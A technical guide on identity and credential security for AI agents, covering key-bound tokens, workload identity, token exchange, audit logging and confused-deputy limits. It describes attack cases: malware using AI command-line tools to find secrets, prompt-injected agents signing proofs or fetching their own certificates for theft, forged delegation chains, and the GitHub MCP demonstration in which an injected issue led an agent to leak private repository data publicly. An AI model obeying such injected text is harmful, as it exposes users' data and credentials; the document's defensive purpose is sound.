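An attacker can copy a private key stored in an ordinary file, just as they can copy a token. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for programmers, took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware also used AI command-line tools it found on those machines to search for secrets. If a DPoP key had been stored beside its token, the malware would have taken both.

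The usual remedy is to keep the key in hardware that signs with it but never releases it, such as a TPM (a security chip found in many computers). Keeping the key in a separate program that runs under another user account is less secure, but ordinary malware in the agent's account still can't read it.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do | Until |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Nothing at a server that checks proofs | – |
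| The token and one used proof | Repeat requests to the same address, if the server doesn't track identifiers | The proof is too old |
| The token and proofs made in advance | One request per proof, or more if the server doesn't track identifiers | The token expires |
| The token and the private key | Anything the token permits, from anywhere | The token expires |
| Control of the agent | Anything the agent may do, through the agent | The operator stops the agent |

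A thief may not need the agent's key. Suppose the release publisher gets its tokens by sending the issuer a password stored in an environment variable. The summariser can copy the password, create its own key pair and request a new token. The issuer binds this token to the summariser's key, so every later check passes.

DPoP doesn't bind a refresh token to the client's key if the client logs in to the issuer, because OAuth already ties the token to that login. If the client logs in with a password, a thief who copies the password and steals the refresh token can get new access tokens. An assessor should check how an agent obtains its token as well as how it uses it.

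### When the attacker controls the agent

An injected agent's requests still carry genuine proofs, because the program around the model signs them as usual. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that web applications have the same problem, because an attacker who can run code inside the client can have it sign new proofs for as long as the client is online.

Binding the token still helps the operator in this case because the attacker has to work through the agent. The operator can identify the right agent from the log and end the attack by stopping that agent. With a stolen bearer token, the attacker could continue from another machine.

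An attacker can still use a stolen token if they also steal proofs signed in advance. If an injected instruction can make the agent's program sign arbitrary proofs, the attacker can have it sign 1,000, with times spread over the next hour, and steal them along with a one-hour token. Even if the operator then stops the agent, the attacker can make up to 1,000 requests before the token expires.

To prevent this, the gateway can require each proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable value that the gateway supplies and periodically changes. The attacker can't sign a value that doesn't exist yet, so the stored proofs fail once the gateway stops accepting the old nonce. The gateway can send the next nonce with an ordinary reply, which avoids an extra exchange. Without nonces, short-lived tokens limit the damage, because each proof contains the hash of one particular token and fails when that token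 expires.

The signing program should also build each proof from the request it is about to send and take the time from its own clock. It should never return a proof to the model or to a command the model starts.

### Agents on the same machine

If the release publisher and the summariser run under the same user account, the summariser can probably read the publisher's key files or ask its signing program for a proof. Moving the key into a TPM prevents the summariser from copying it, but not necessarily from using it. According to Ganesan, most desktop operating systems can't prove to the hardware which process requested a signature.

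A signing program can check which process is calling and which program started it, but an attacker with administrator access can defeat this software check. Giving each agent its own user account or container is a better start, provided that each can access only its own key. Separate virtual machines isolate the agents more strongly.

An assessor can extend the earlier test of copying one agent's token into another agent's environment. The assessor first copies only the token, and the gateway should refuse the request. Then, from the second agent's account, the assessor tries to read the first agent's key and to get a signature from the first agent's signing program. If either attempt succeeds, the gateway can't tell the two agents apart.

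### Services that don't check the proof

A token's fingerprint has no effect unless the receiving server checks it. Fett and colleagues expect services that support only bearer tokens to accept key-bound ones too, because such services normally ignore fields they don't recognise. This makes it easier to introduce DPoP gradually, since agents can start using key-bound tokens before every service is ready. Meanwhile, a thief can use a stolen token at any service that doesn't yet check the fingerprint.

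The issuer can also answer an agent's correct proof with an unbound token, whose `token_type` is `Bearer` instead of `DPoP`. If the operator requires binding, the agent's program should check this value and discard any unbound token. Without this check, the program may keep signing proofs that don't protect the token.

If a service doesn't check proofs, the gateway can check them before forwarding the call, as Hartman recommends. The summariser's stolen token then fails at the gateway, even though the registry doesn't support DPoP.

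This works if agents address the gateway as an ordinary web server. Some brokers instead act as a network proxy and receive the agent's token in the `Proxy-Authorization` header, which programs commonly use when their proxy settings contain a password. The standard forbids DPoP in that header, so mutual TLS between the agent and the proxy is the better choice there.

The upstream key behind the gateway is usually still a bearer credential, so a thief who copies it can use it without further proof. Some services let customers restrict a key to certain network addresses. Where that option exists, the operator should allow only the gateway's addresses.

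### Ganesan's Agent Authenticator

The measures so far protect the key but don't limit what an agent can use it to sign. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, protects the key and also limits that. It borrows from passkeys, which people use to log in to websites. A person's device holds a separate private key for each site, and the browser determines which site is asking, so a fake site can't get a signature for the real one even if it fools the person. Agents can't use passkeys unattended, because a person must confirm each login.

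In the design, the authenticator is a separate program that keeps a separate key for each pair of agent and service in secure hardware. The runtime, which launches the agent and owns its network connections, does the browser's job. It takes the destination from the live encrypted connection, and the model cannot supply a different one. If an injected instruction sends the agent to an attacker's server, the authenticator has no key for that server.

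Before the release publisher can use its key, a person signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, the minimum protection for the key, and an expiry date. Publishing a release would then take five steps:

1. The registry sends a challenge that works only once.
2. The authenticator checks the destination and the action against the mandate.
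3. If the mandate requires approval, the authenticator sends a summary of the action to the person's phone, and the person approves it with a passkey. The approval covers that one action.
4. The authenticator signs the destination, the challenge, the action, a hash of the mandate, and a counter that rises with every use.
5. The registry checks the signature and issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

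If the counter fails to rise, somebody may have cloned the key, and the registry revokes it.

The summariser would have no key for publishing, and the authenticator would not sign for a process outside the group it launched. A release publisher compromised by prompt injection could still request a malicious release, but the request would appear on somebody's phone. The registry should also limit the resulting token to the approved release. Otherwise the agent could use the token to upload a different file, because an ordinary DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body.

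If a service supports none of the required standards, the authenticator can obtain an ordinary token through a broker and keep it from the model. Ganesan rates key protection on four levels, from software keys (lowest) to hardware that also isolates the agent's code (highest). Actions that use an ordinary token can't rank above the second-lowest level.

Ganesan has not fully implemented the design, so its speed and usability have not been measured. The security analysis is informal. Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents, including Comment and Control and the Nx attack, and contained the other two. For Nx, this assumes that developers have no old credentials on disk. A developer who keeps an ordinary access token for a service that hasn't adopted the design could still lose it to the same malware.

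Another uncertainty is whether approvers will read the summaries. Someone whose agent publishes once a month has a reason to, but someone who gets 30 requests a day may start approving them without looking. Ganesan limits approvals to the actions named in the mandate and says that user studies are needed.

### Which platforms accept key-bound tokens

Google Cloud binds its agents' credentials to keys by default. Its documentation describes a standard policy that enforces both mutual TLS and DPoP. *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that an agent's tokens work only from its intended environment, such as a particular container. The check can also take place at a gateway. According to *Context-Aware Access agent security*, agents that use mutual TLS to call Google's services must go through Google's Agent Gateway.

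Google Cloud says stolen credentials cannot be replayed. That is reasonable for a token copied out of the container, but a prompt-injected agent inside the container can still use the token. The binding covers tokens for Google's own cloud. Google Cloud explains that a separate component manages API keys and OAuth tokens for other services. Those credentials are only as well protected as each service allows.

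Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has long used signed requests. Classmethod (2026) compares two ways for an agent to connect to the AWS MCP Server. In one, the agent signs each request with Amazon's SigV4 scheme and sends no OAuth access token. In the other, it uses an OAuth access token that lasts an hour, with a refresh token that lasts up to 12 hours. SigV4 keeps the signing key out of the request, but malware can still copy a key stored in a file. The login code in AWS's toolkit for the Rust programming language also builds DPoP proofs, but that doesn't establish that the MCP server's OAuth tokens are key-bound, so an operator should test whether they are.

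MCP has no finished DPoP specification. A proposal was already in review when the maintainers published an earlier 2026 roadmap, but the July 2026 release made other changes to authorization. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, still lists finalising DPoP as a goal, and the responsible working group is still forming. The maintainers have moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and the roadmap does not firmly commit them to including DPoP in it. Until the specification is finished, a company that controls both its MCP clients and its servers can add DPoP itself, but it can't expect outside clients to support it.

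DPoP also needs web request headers, which many local MCP servers don't use because they exchange messages directly with the agent's program. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes a format that puts the token and proof in one package and would work over such connections. The proposal is an individual's draft, and the May version was due to expire on 20 November.

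DPoP is already in regular use outside agent platforms. According to WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), the social network Bluesky requires it for every authorized request, and FAPI 2.0, a security profile for banking and other sensitive services, accepts it as one of two methods. An agent therefore needs a key to post to Bluesky but, if Posta's account of GitHub is right, not to use a GitHub personal access token.

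For any other service, an operator can start by checking the issuer's published settings. `dpop_signing_alg_values_supported` indicates support for DPoP, and `tls_client_certificate_bound_access_tokens` set to true indicates support for certificate-bound tokens. These settings describe only the issuer, not the service that receives the token, so the operator should also send that service three harmless requests: one with a correct proof, one with no proof, and one with a proof from a different key. Only the first should succeed. The other two are needed because a server that never checks proofs would also accept the first.

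## How to give each agent an identity and record who acts for whom

A key-bound token identifies an agent correctly only if the issuer gave it to the right program. The issuer therefore needs a way to recognise each program, and the operator must first decide what counts as one agent.

### What counts as one agent

The issue reader is a single configured agent, but it may run in 200 sessions a day. A session can include several tasks, and a task can involve sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. An operator could give a separate identity to any of these.

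| Unit with its own identity | What the log can show | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| All of one user's agents | Whose agents sent the request | Little setup, but the agents share permissions and the operator can't stop just one |
| Deployment (one configured agent, however many copies run) | Which configured agent sent it | One registration per agent; all its sessions look alike |
| Session | Which run of the agent sent it | Something must create identities automatically, and nobody can list them in a rule beforehand |
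| Task | Which piece of work it belonged to | A new credential for each task, and a rule for where one task ends |
| Sub-agent | Which helper sent it | A separate process and key for each helper, and a record of who started it |

The deployment is usually the right unit for permissions, because an operator who allows the release publisher to publish has no reason to change that permission from one session to the next. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the identity exists. They ask for a separate identifier in the logs to connect the requests in one transaction.

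Session identities are most useful for agents that read text from strangers. Suppose each of the issue reader's 200 sessions handles one bug report, and one session makes a suspicious request. If the log identifies the session, an investigator can check one report for an injected instruction, whereas a log that shows only the deployment may force them to search all 200. The program that launches the sessions can add a session number to the log without issuing 200 credentials. But then one session could use another's number unless the launcher also controls what each session sends.

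Small units work only if nobody has to set them up by hand. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton (2026), who works at Anthropic, explains that customers of an agent platform create an agent for each channel, code repository or pipeline, but the person creating it usually isn't allowed to create credentials at the services it will use. Nobody issues a credential for each agent, so every agent in the installation shares one.

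Carleton proposes that a service trust the platform once and then accept any new agent the platform vouches for. The service bases permissions on properties such as the agent's group or role, since it can't already have a rule for a new agent. The platform must never reuse a retired agent's identifier for a new agent. Otherwise the new agent could inherit the old one's permissions, and an investigator would find both agents' actions under the same identifier.

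### How SPIRE checks a machine and a process

A workload identity is a cryptographic identity that a running program receives after checks on where and how it runs. SPIFFE is a widely used set of standards for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements them. The release publisher's identity might be `spiffe://example.com/agent/release-publisher`, where `example.com` identifies the company and `/agent/release-publisher` identifies the program.

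SPIRE has a central server and a helper on every machine. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", although it involves no AI.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a process that would go like this for the release publisher:

1. **Register the program.** The operator tells the server which identity to issue and what properties a program must have to receive it, such as a particular user account on a particular group of machines.
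2. **Check the machine.** When the helper starts, it sends the server proof of where it is running. On Amazon's cloud this is an identity document for the machine, and the server asks Amazon whether it is valid.
3. **Prepare the identities.** The server sends the helper only the registrations that apply to that machine. The helper obtains certificates for them and keeps them ready.
4. **Receive a request.** The release publisher asks the helper for its identity over a connection that stays inside the machine. It presents no password.
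5. **Check the process.** The helper asks the operating system which process is calling. It then looks up that process's properties, such as its user account, its file path, or the service account that a Kubernetes cluster has assigned to it.
6. **Issue the identity.** If the properties match the registration, the helper hands over the release publisher's certificate.

Because step 4 uses no password, the summariser has nothing to copy that would get it a token in the release publisher's name. If the summariser runs under a different user account from the publisher, it gets its own identity however it phrases the request.

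Machines outside a cloud need another proof for step 2. SPIRE can use a key held in a TPM or a single-use join token that the operator creates for the helper.

SPIRE issues identities in more than one format. The X.509 format is a certificate with a private key, which the agent can use for mutual TLS. According to Identra's *What is SPIFFE?*, the certificate lasts an hour by default. The JWT format is a signed token that lasts five minutes by default. Kasselman and colleagues point out that it is a bearer credential, so an operator who wants to know which agent sent a request should use the certificate wherever the gateway supports it. SPIFFE also defines a newer token format, the WIT-SVID, which is bound to a key.

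Someone with administrator access to a machine can probably obtain every identity registered for it, because the helper keeps them all ready and relies on the operating system to identify the caller. Step 3 confines the damage to that machine. If the release publisher has its own machine, an attacker who takes over the summariser's machine won't find a publishing certificate on it.

### What the identity check can't distinguish

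SPIRE identifies a process by properties that the operator chose, so two agents with the same properties get the same identity. This often happens when a coordinating agent runs its sub-agents inside its own process, because they are all one process to the operating system. A gateway that checks certificates can't distinguish the sub-agents, even if they have different instructions and tools. The coordinator can label each request with the sub-agent that made it, but the label is only as reliable as the coordinator.

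Containers cause a similar problem. If the registration requires only a certain service account, every program in a container with that account qualifies, including any command the model starts. An injected instruction could make the agent run a command that requests an identity from the helper. The helper would return the agent's real certificate and private key, and the attacker could send them out and use them elsewhere until the certificate expired.

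The remedy is to run the model's commands under a different user account, or in a different container, from the program that makes authenticated requests, so that the commands fail step 5. Giving them no connection to the helper is safer still. Bu (2026), in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, argues for a similar separation, so that if an injection misleads the agent's planning part, the part that uses credentials can still enforce its own narrower policy. Kasselman and colleagues added a related rule to their latest version that the language model must have no access to the agent's credentials.

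An assessor can test the separation by having each agent's command tool request an identity from the helper. No command should receive one. The assessor should then start the same program under a second agent's account and check that the helper returns a different identity.

SPIRE also doesn't check what text the model has read. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". An operator can build the agent's standing instructions into the container image and register the image's hash, so that nobody can change the instructions and keep the identity. But a bug report arrives after the agent has its certificate. Under every method in this section, the issue reader keeps the same identity after it reads an injected instruction.

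### A request through several hops

So far the agent has called the gateway directly. Suppose instead that one of the company's internal agents coordinates the others. Dana, who works in human resources, asks the coordinator for a summary of a document. The coordinator passes the job to the summariser, which requests the document through the gateway. If every connection uses mutual TLS, each receiver learns who is at the other end:

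| Connection | Whose identity the receiver can verify |
|---|---|
| Dana to the coordinator | Dana's, through a login |
| Coordinator to the summariser | The coordinator's |
| Summariser to a load balancer | The summariser's |
| Load balancer to the gateway | The load balancer's |
| Gateway to the document service | The gateway's |

The gateway in this chain receives a valid certificate, but the certificate belongs to the load balancer. Kasselman and colleagues warn that proxies, gateways and load balancers often end one encrypted connection and start another, and that the identity proved on the first doesn't carry over to the second.

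An agent can avoid this loss by attaching its proof to the request itself. WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, is developing a Workload Proof Token to do this. The token is a short signed message, sent in a request header, that contains the intended receiver, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the agent's identity token. It works much like the DPoP proofs described earlier. The load balancer passes the header along, so the gateway can verify that the summariser signed it.

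The gateway can now identify the summariser as the sender of the request. It still can't trace the request back through the coordinator to Dana, who asked for the document, unless the request also carries information about the earlier hops.

### Why forwarding a token hides the agent

The simplest way to pass on Dana's identity is to forward her token. The coordinator gives it to the summariser, which presents it to the gateway, and the gateway logs a request from Dana. Neither agent appears in the log entry, so it looks the same as if Dana had requested the document herself. The summariser can also use the token anywhere Dana can.

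Kasselman and colleagues call it an anti-pattern for a tool to forward the token it received from an agent. Binding the token to a key blocks simple forwarding, because the summariser can't prove that it holds the coordinator's key. The coordinator could still sign proofs for the summariser, which would again hide the summariser from the gateway.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July 2026, requires an MCP server to check that each token was issued specifically for it. Servers "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". The client must name the server it wants a token for in the `resource` parameter, so that the issuer can write that server into the token.

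The rule has gaps that an assessor should know about:

- Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server without it has no tokens to check.
- The rule covers servers that agents reach over the web. Local servers take their credentials from the environment.
- The Model Context Protocol (2026) security requirements acknowledge that the `resource` parameter binds a token to one server only if the issuer supports it.

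MCP also doesn't specify what a server should do instead of forwarding. An MCP server for documents still has to call the document service, and tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) criticized the specification in May for leaving the method to each implementer. There was an open request on the project's repository for explicit support for token exchange, but the July version doesn't appear to have added it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes the six changes to authorization, such as those for finding the right issuer, checking which issuer sent a response, and requesting refresh tokens.

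Two tests show whether a server follows the rule. In the first, the assessor sends the server a token that the same issuer created for a different server. The server should refuse it with status 401. In the second, the assessor connects the server to a test service instead of the real one, makes an ordinary request and checks which credential reaches the test service. If it is the token the assessor sent, the server forwards tokens and fails the test.

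### Exchanging a token

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, the internet standard RFC 8693, offers an alternative to forwarding. An agent sends the issuer the token it received and proof of its own identity, and gets back a new token for the next hop. Dana's request would go through these steps:

1. Dana logs in, and the coordinator receives a token that represents her and is valid only at the coordinator.
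2. The coordinator sends this token to the issuer as the `subject_token` and its own identity as the `actor_token`. It asks for a token that works at the summariser.
3. The issuer returns a token with Dana as the user and the coordinator as the acting agent.
4. The summariser exchanges that token in the same way, and asks for one that works at the gateway.

The gateway would receive a token with contents like these:

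```
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.example.com",
  "aud": "https://gateway.example.com",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agent/summariser",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agent/coordinator" }
  },
  "scope": "documents:read",
  "exp": 1796437800,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the summariser's public key" }
}
```

`sub` identifies the user, the outer `act` identifies the agent making the request for that user, and the inner `act` identifies the agent that acted before it. `aud` restricts the token to the gateway, and `cnf` binds the token to the summariser's key.

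RFC 8693 makes the actor token optional, and an issuer may return a token that identifies only Dana. The standard calls this impersonation, and it hides the agent as completely as forwarding does. An operator should set the issuer to refuse exchanges by agents that don't prove their own identity, and the gateway to refuse agents' tokens without an `act` field.

Issuers also differ in where they put the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, a standard field for the application that obtained the token. These two fields are enough when one agent acts for one user. Since `client_id` can name only one agent, a chain like Dana's also needs the nested `act` fields, or a log at the issuer that connects each new token to the one it replaced.

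### Permitting only what both may do

Once a request identifies both the user and the agent, the gateway can check the permissions of each and allow the request only if both are permitted to take that action.

Suppose the document service holds personnel files and a staff handbook. Dana may read both, but Luis, an engineer, may read only the handbook. The HR assistant, another of the company's internal agents, may read both, but the operator doesn't trust the summariser with personnel files.

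| Request | User may | Agent may | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana asks the HR assistant for a personnel file | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Dana asks the summariser for a personnel file | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Luis asks the HR assistant for a personnel file | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Luis asks the summariser for the handbook | Yes | Yes | Allow |

If a gateway checked only the agent, Luis could read personnel files through the HR assistant. This mistake is easy to make because an agent that serves a whole department needs broad access, and anyone who can talk to the agent can then use that access. If the gateway checked only the user, the summariser could read Dana's files as soon as she gave it any job.

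Token exchange doesn't apply this rule automatically. The issuer can apply it by putting only the shared permissions into the new token, or the service can check both parties' permissions when the request arrives. Kasselman and colleagues require services to use both identifiers when deciding access. Checking at the service is more precise because an issuer usually works with broad labels such as `documents:read`, which don't distinguish a handbook from a personnel file.

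The rule also still allows much misuse. If the HR assistant reads an injected instruction while working for Dana, it can fetch any personnel file, because she and the assistant are both allowed to read all of them.

When several agents act in a chain, the operator has to decide whether a request should depend on the coordinator's permissions as well as those of the agent making it. Under RFC 8693, only the current actor is relevant to access decisions, and earlier actors are listed for information. Requiring every agent in the chain to have permission is safer, because otherwise an agent that may not read personnel files can ask one that may. But the coordinator then needs every permission that any of its sub-agents will use, which makes it the most valuable agent to attack.

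Sweeney's draft on credential delegation requires any token an agent passes on to carry strictly fewer permissions than the agent has. Taken literally, this stops an agent from handing on its whole job unchanged. In practice, the agent can comply by giving the token a shorter time limit or fewer permitted calls.

### Chains that never happened

A signed token can name two nested agents even if those two agents didn't both handle the request. Sweeney describes an attack on RFC 8693 that was disclosed on the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026. An agent in the middle of a chain presents a user's token from one job together with an actor's token from another. If the issuer checks only that each token is genuine, it combines them into a properly signed token for a delegation that never took place.

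For example, the summariser might hold a token for Dana from Monday's job and a copy of the HR assistant's identity token from Tuesday's job. It could present both to obtain a new token, in which the HR assistant appears to act for Dana. The gateway would then let the summariser read personnel files and would log the HR assistant as the agent that read them.

Sweeney's remedy is a signed receipt for every hop. The receipt records the old token, the new token, the delegating agent, the receiving agent and the permissions it received. An investigator can follow the receipts back to when the user gave consent.

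An operator who runs the issuer can block the attack in the example above with less work. The issuer should accept a user's token only from the agent it was issued to, and should require the actor's token to match the identity the caller proves on the connection. The summariser fails the second check because it can't present the HR assistant's certificate. RFC 8693 also has an optional field, `may_act`, that records in advance who may act for the token's user.

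### Inside one service and between companies

Many tools consist of smaller services that call one another, and each call could forward a token. For these internal calls, Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens, another IETF draft. The tool exchanges the incoming access token for a transaction token, which identifies the user and contains the details of the transaction and a unique identifier. A thief who finds the token for a $50 payment in a log can't use it to pay $5,000 or as an access token.

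Requests to another company need a different arrangement, because that company has its own issuer and doesn't accept tokens from Dana's. Under the IETF's draft on identity chaining, the agent first requests a signed statement from its own issuer, addressed to the other company's issuer, then exchanges it there for an access token. According to Sweeney, the IETF approved this draft for publication in 2026. The method preserves the identities between companies but doesn't limit what each agent along the way may do.

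### What to record

Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum contents of an audit record and require that nobody can alter a record without leaving traces. For the refused request in which Dana asked the summariser for a personnel file, a record that follows the list might contain:

| Field | Example | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Summariser | `act` field, plus proof of the summariser's key |
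| User | Dana | `sub` field, which the issuer signed |
| Resource | Personnel file 1182 | The request |
| Action and decision | Read, refused | The request and the gateway's rule |
| Time and correlation identifier | 02:14:07, `req-58c1` | The gateway's clock and its own counter |
| Risk information behind the decision | Machine check passed | The identity system |
| Revocations and their causes | None | The issuer |

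The minimum list doesn't include the earlier agents in the chain, but the draft recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain, so the gateway should also save the inner `act` field. Without it, an investigator who finds an odd request from the summariser can't tell whether the coordinator passed on a bad instruction or the summariser acted alone.

The correlation identifier connects the gateway's record with those of the coordinator, the summariser and the document service. A caller that can choose this identifier can attach its request to somebody else's job, so the gateway should create its own and save the caller's in a separate field. The gateway should also send the identifier it created to the document service, which otherwise receives only the gateway's upstream key. The logs should contain a token's identifier or hash, never the token itself.

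### The IETF drafts on agent identity

Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation. The framework by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced furthest. The WIMSE group has adopted it, and the IETF's page for the draft, updated on 9 September 2026, lists the group's `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` as its replacement. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which isn't yet a standard. Most of the framework's recommendations come from other documents, some of which are also drafts.

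| Draft | Status | What gets an identity | Acting for a user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by a working group | A running program | Yes, through OAuth | Leaves the details of delegation to other documents |
| Carleton | Individual draft, first version, August 2026 | An agent hosted by a platform | No | Uses a bearer credential; most sections are placeholders |
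| Sweeney | Individual draft, first version, July 2026 | Normally a session, through a new key pair | Yes, in detail | Doesn't check which program holds the key |

A fourth draft, *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, is in its third version and also aims to give agents independent identities and a way to manage their credentials.

The main disagreement is over how an agent gets its first identity. SPIRE requires an operator to register each program. Sweeney considers this a gap because agents may appear and disappear within minutes, and instead has each agent create a key pair when it starts. In this design, the server that issues tokens must not reject a key merely because it is new. This is convenient, but the identity shows only that requests come from the same key holder. The summariser could create ten key pairs and appear as ten new agents. Sweeney lets the server require a user to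 approve particular agents or their operators, but the identity then depends on what the user knew when approving.

In Carleton's design, the service trusts the platform to identify each agent correctly. That suits a company that rents agents and can't inspect the machines they run on. The company with eight agents knows all of them in advance and runs most of them itself, so registering them with SPIRE takes little work and gives stronger evidence of their identity. But if the supplier's summariser runs on the supplier's machines, the company can verify only that a request came from the supplier.

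Operators can do all of this before the drafts are finished, because SPIFFE identities, certificate-bound tokens and RFC 8693 already exist. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and WIMSE, together, as the only production-ready entry in their survey of standards. They add that this entry covers identity but not authorization, so operators still have to write the rules about who may do what.

### How finely Anthropic's agent tokens distinguish agents

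Claude Tag, a product in public beta, lets staff give work to Anthropic's model Claude in the messaging service Slack. According to Anthropic's documentation, each of these agents has an identity that the customer's gateway can check. When Claude needs to use one of the customer's systems, Anthropic creates a signed token that is valid for 10 minutes. A proxy outside the sandbox where Claude works attaches the token to the request, and neither the model nor the sandbox receives it.

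Each Slack channel has its own agent, which the `sub` field identifies in the form `wimse://identity.anthropic.com/org/<organization>/agent/<agent>`. If somebody deletes and recreates a channel, the new agent has a new identifier. A gateway can therefore distinguish the agent in the HR channel from the one in the engineering channel, but it can't distinguish between two sessions in the same channel.

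The gateway also can't tell which person made a request. According to Anthropic's reference page, the token carries no claims about that person, so the gateway can't apply the rule that permits only what both the user and the agent may do. Everyone who can give Claude instructions in a channel can in effect use that channel's permissions, so an operator should connect the personnel files only to channels whose members may all read them. To find out who made a particular request, an investigator has to compare the gateway's log with the Slack messages from around the same time.

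The gateway has to check each token's signature, issuer, audience, expiry time and subject. The subject needs particular care because standard software libraries don't check it. Anthropic uses a single issuer for all customers, so a genuine signature proves only that Anthropic issued the token to one of them. Tokens for Amazon's cloud also share one audience across all customers, so a rule there that left out the subject would accept another company's agent. Carleton's draft would prevent this by requiring a separate issuer for each customer, but it doesn't describe an Anthropic product or represent the company's plans.

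Anthropic recommends listing the exact subjects of the customer's own agents. Accepting every subject that begins with the organisation's prefix is looser, because it also admits agents in channels created later. The console has a live test that checks whether a gateway refuses a token from outside the organisation. It has no such test for connections to Amazon's cloud, Google Cloud or OAuth issuers, so the customer has to check those by hand.

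The agent sends the token as a bearer token and may reuse it for about five minutes, so a gateway that refused repeated identifiers, as a server may with DPoP proofs, would block legitimate requests. Anyone who copied a token from the gateway's logs could use it at that gateway until it expired, which is another reason to log only the subject and the decision.

### What the cloud platforms can check

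Amazon's cloud and Google Cloud can both exchange Anthropic's tokens for short-lived cloud credentials. According to Anthropic, an access rule in Amazon's cloud can use only the token's subject and audience, while a rule in Google Cloud can also use the field that contains the customer's organisation. Neither can grant access based on who made the request, because the token doesn't identify that person.

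Google Cloud also issues identities to agents that run on its platform and binds their tokens to an environment such as a container. The binding distinguishes agents in different containers. If a coordinator and its sub-agents share a container, the binding alone doesn't distinguish them, for the same reason that SPIRE can't.

A customer's agent may also have to identify itself to a model provider. Anthropic's Claude API accepts signed tokens from a customer's identity system in place of an API key. In *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, a tutorial from WSO2, which makes such a system, the agent logs in under its own identifier, receives a signed token and exchanges it for a short-lived Claude token. The agent no longer holds a long-lived API key, and the identity system can identify which agent requested each token.

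In the tutorial's first step, however, the agent logs in with a secret, which another agent could share or copy. An assessor reviewing any of these products should trace the chain of tokens back to that first step and find out what the agent had to prove there.

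## How to limit what a correctly identified agent can be made to do

A gateway that correctly identifies the issue reader still can't tell whether a stranger's bug report prompted the request, because tokens identify agents and users, not who wrote the text an agent has read. Ganesan acknowledges the same limit in the Agent Authenticator, where an injected agent can misuse any service its mandate permits.

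Checking the user's permissions too doesn't help when, as with Dana and the HR assistant, the agent is working for someone who has access.

### Hardy's confused deputy

Hardy described this problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, using a case from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there.

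Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

The operating system had identified the compiler correctly. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had "authority stemming from two sources", its own permission and the customer's, and no way to indicate which one it meant to use. An agent that reads text from strangers is in a similar position:

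| At Tymshare | With the issue reader |
|---|---|
| The compiler may write in SYSX | The agent's token permits certain actions |
| The customer may run the compiler but not change billing records | The stranger may file a bug report but not use the agent's token |
| The customer supplies a file name | The stranger supplies an instruction |
| The operating system checks the compiler's permission | The gateway checks the agent's permission |

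Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would have one capability for its statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer who can't write to the billing file has no capability for that file, and so can't give one to the compiler.

Capabilities alone are not enough for an agent, because the model chooses which ones to use based on the text it reads. The compiler's choice of capability for each output was fixed in code that a customer couldn't change. If a single session has one capability to read private code and another to post in public, an injected instruction can make the agent use both. The operator therefore has to keep dangerous combinations of capabilities out of the session.

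### The GitHub MCP demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates such a combination with GitHub's official MCP server. The user in the demonstration had a public repository containing a simple game, and several private ones. One broad token covered them all. An attacker filed an issue with an injected instruction in the public repository, and the user asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, then did three things:

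1. It read the issues in the public repository.
2. It read the user's private repositories.
3. It opened a pull request in the public repository that described what it had found.

Anyone could then read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America. The attacker didn't need to steal a credential. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out.

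The token permitted each of the three actions, so a gateway that checks each call separately would have allowed them all. To block any of them, the gateway would have had to keep a record of what the session had already done. Invariant Labs proposes allowing only one repository per session, which would have blocked the second action. A gateway could instead refuse any public write after a session has read something private, which would have blocked the third. Under that rule, an agent can work across several private repositories, but it can't consult private code before fixing a public bug.

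Both rules fail if an agent can carry text from one session to the next. It could save private text in its memory and post it in a later session that has read no private repository. To prevent this, the gateway would have to treat that memory as private too.

### What GitHub has changed

GitHub has made several changes since the demonstration, and each addresses part of the attack. According to GitHub (2025), its MCP server began scanning for secrets in tool calls that involve public repositories in August 2025. The scan can catch a recognisable key, but not a salary or a travel plan, because these match no pattern for secrets.

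In December, GitHub (2025) began removing invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. It also added an optional lockdown mode, which hides content in public repositories written by anyone who can't push code there. This mode would have hidden the attacker's issue from the agent, but it would also hide most bug reports from the issue reader. GitHub lists issue triage as a case for turning it off.

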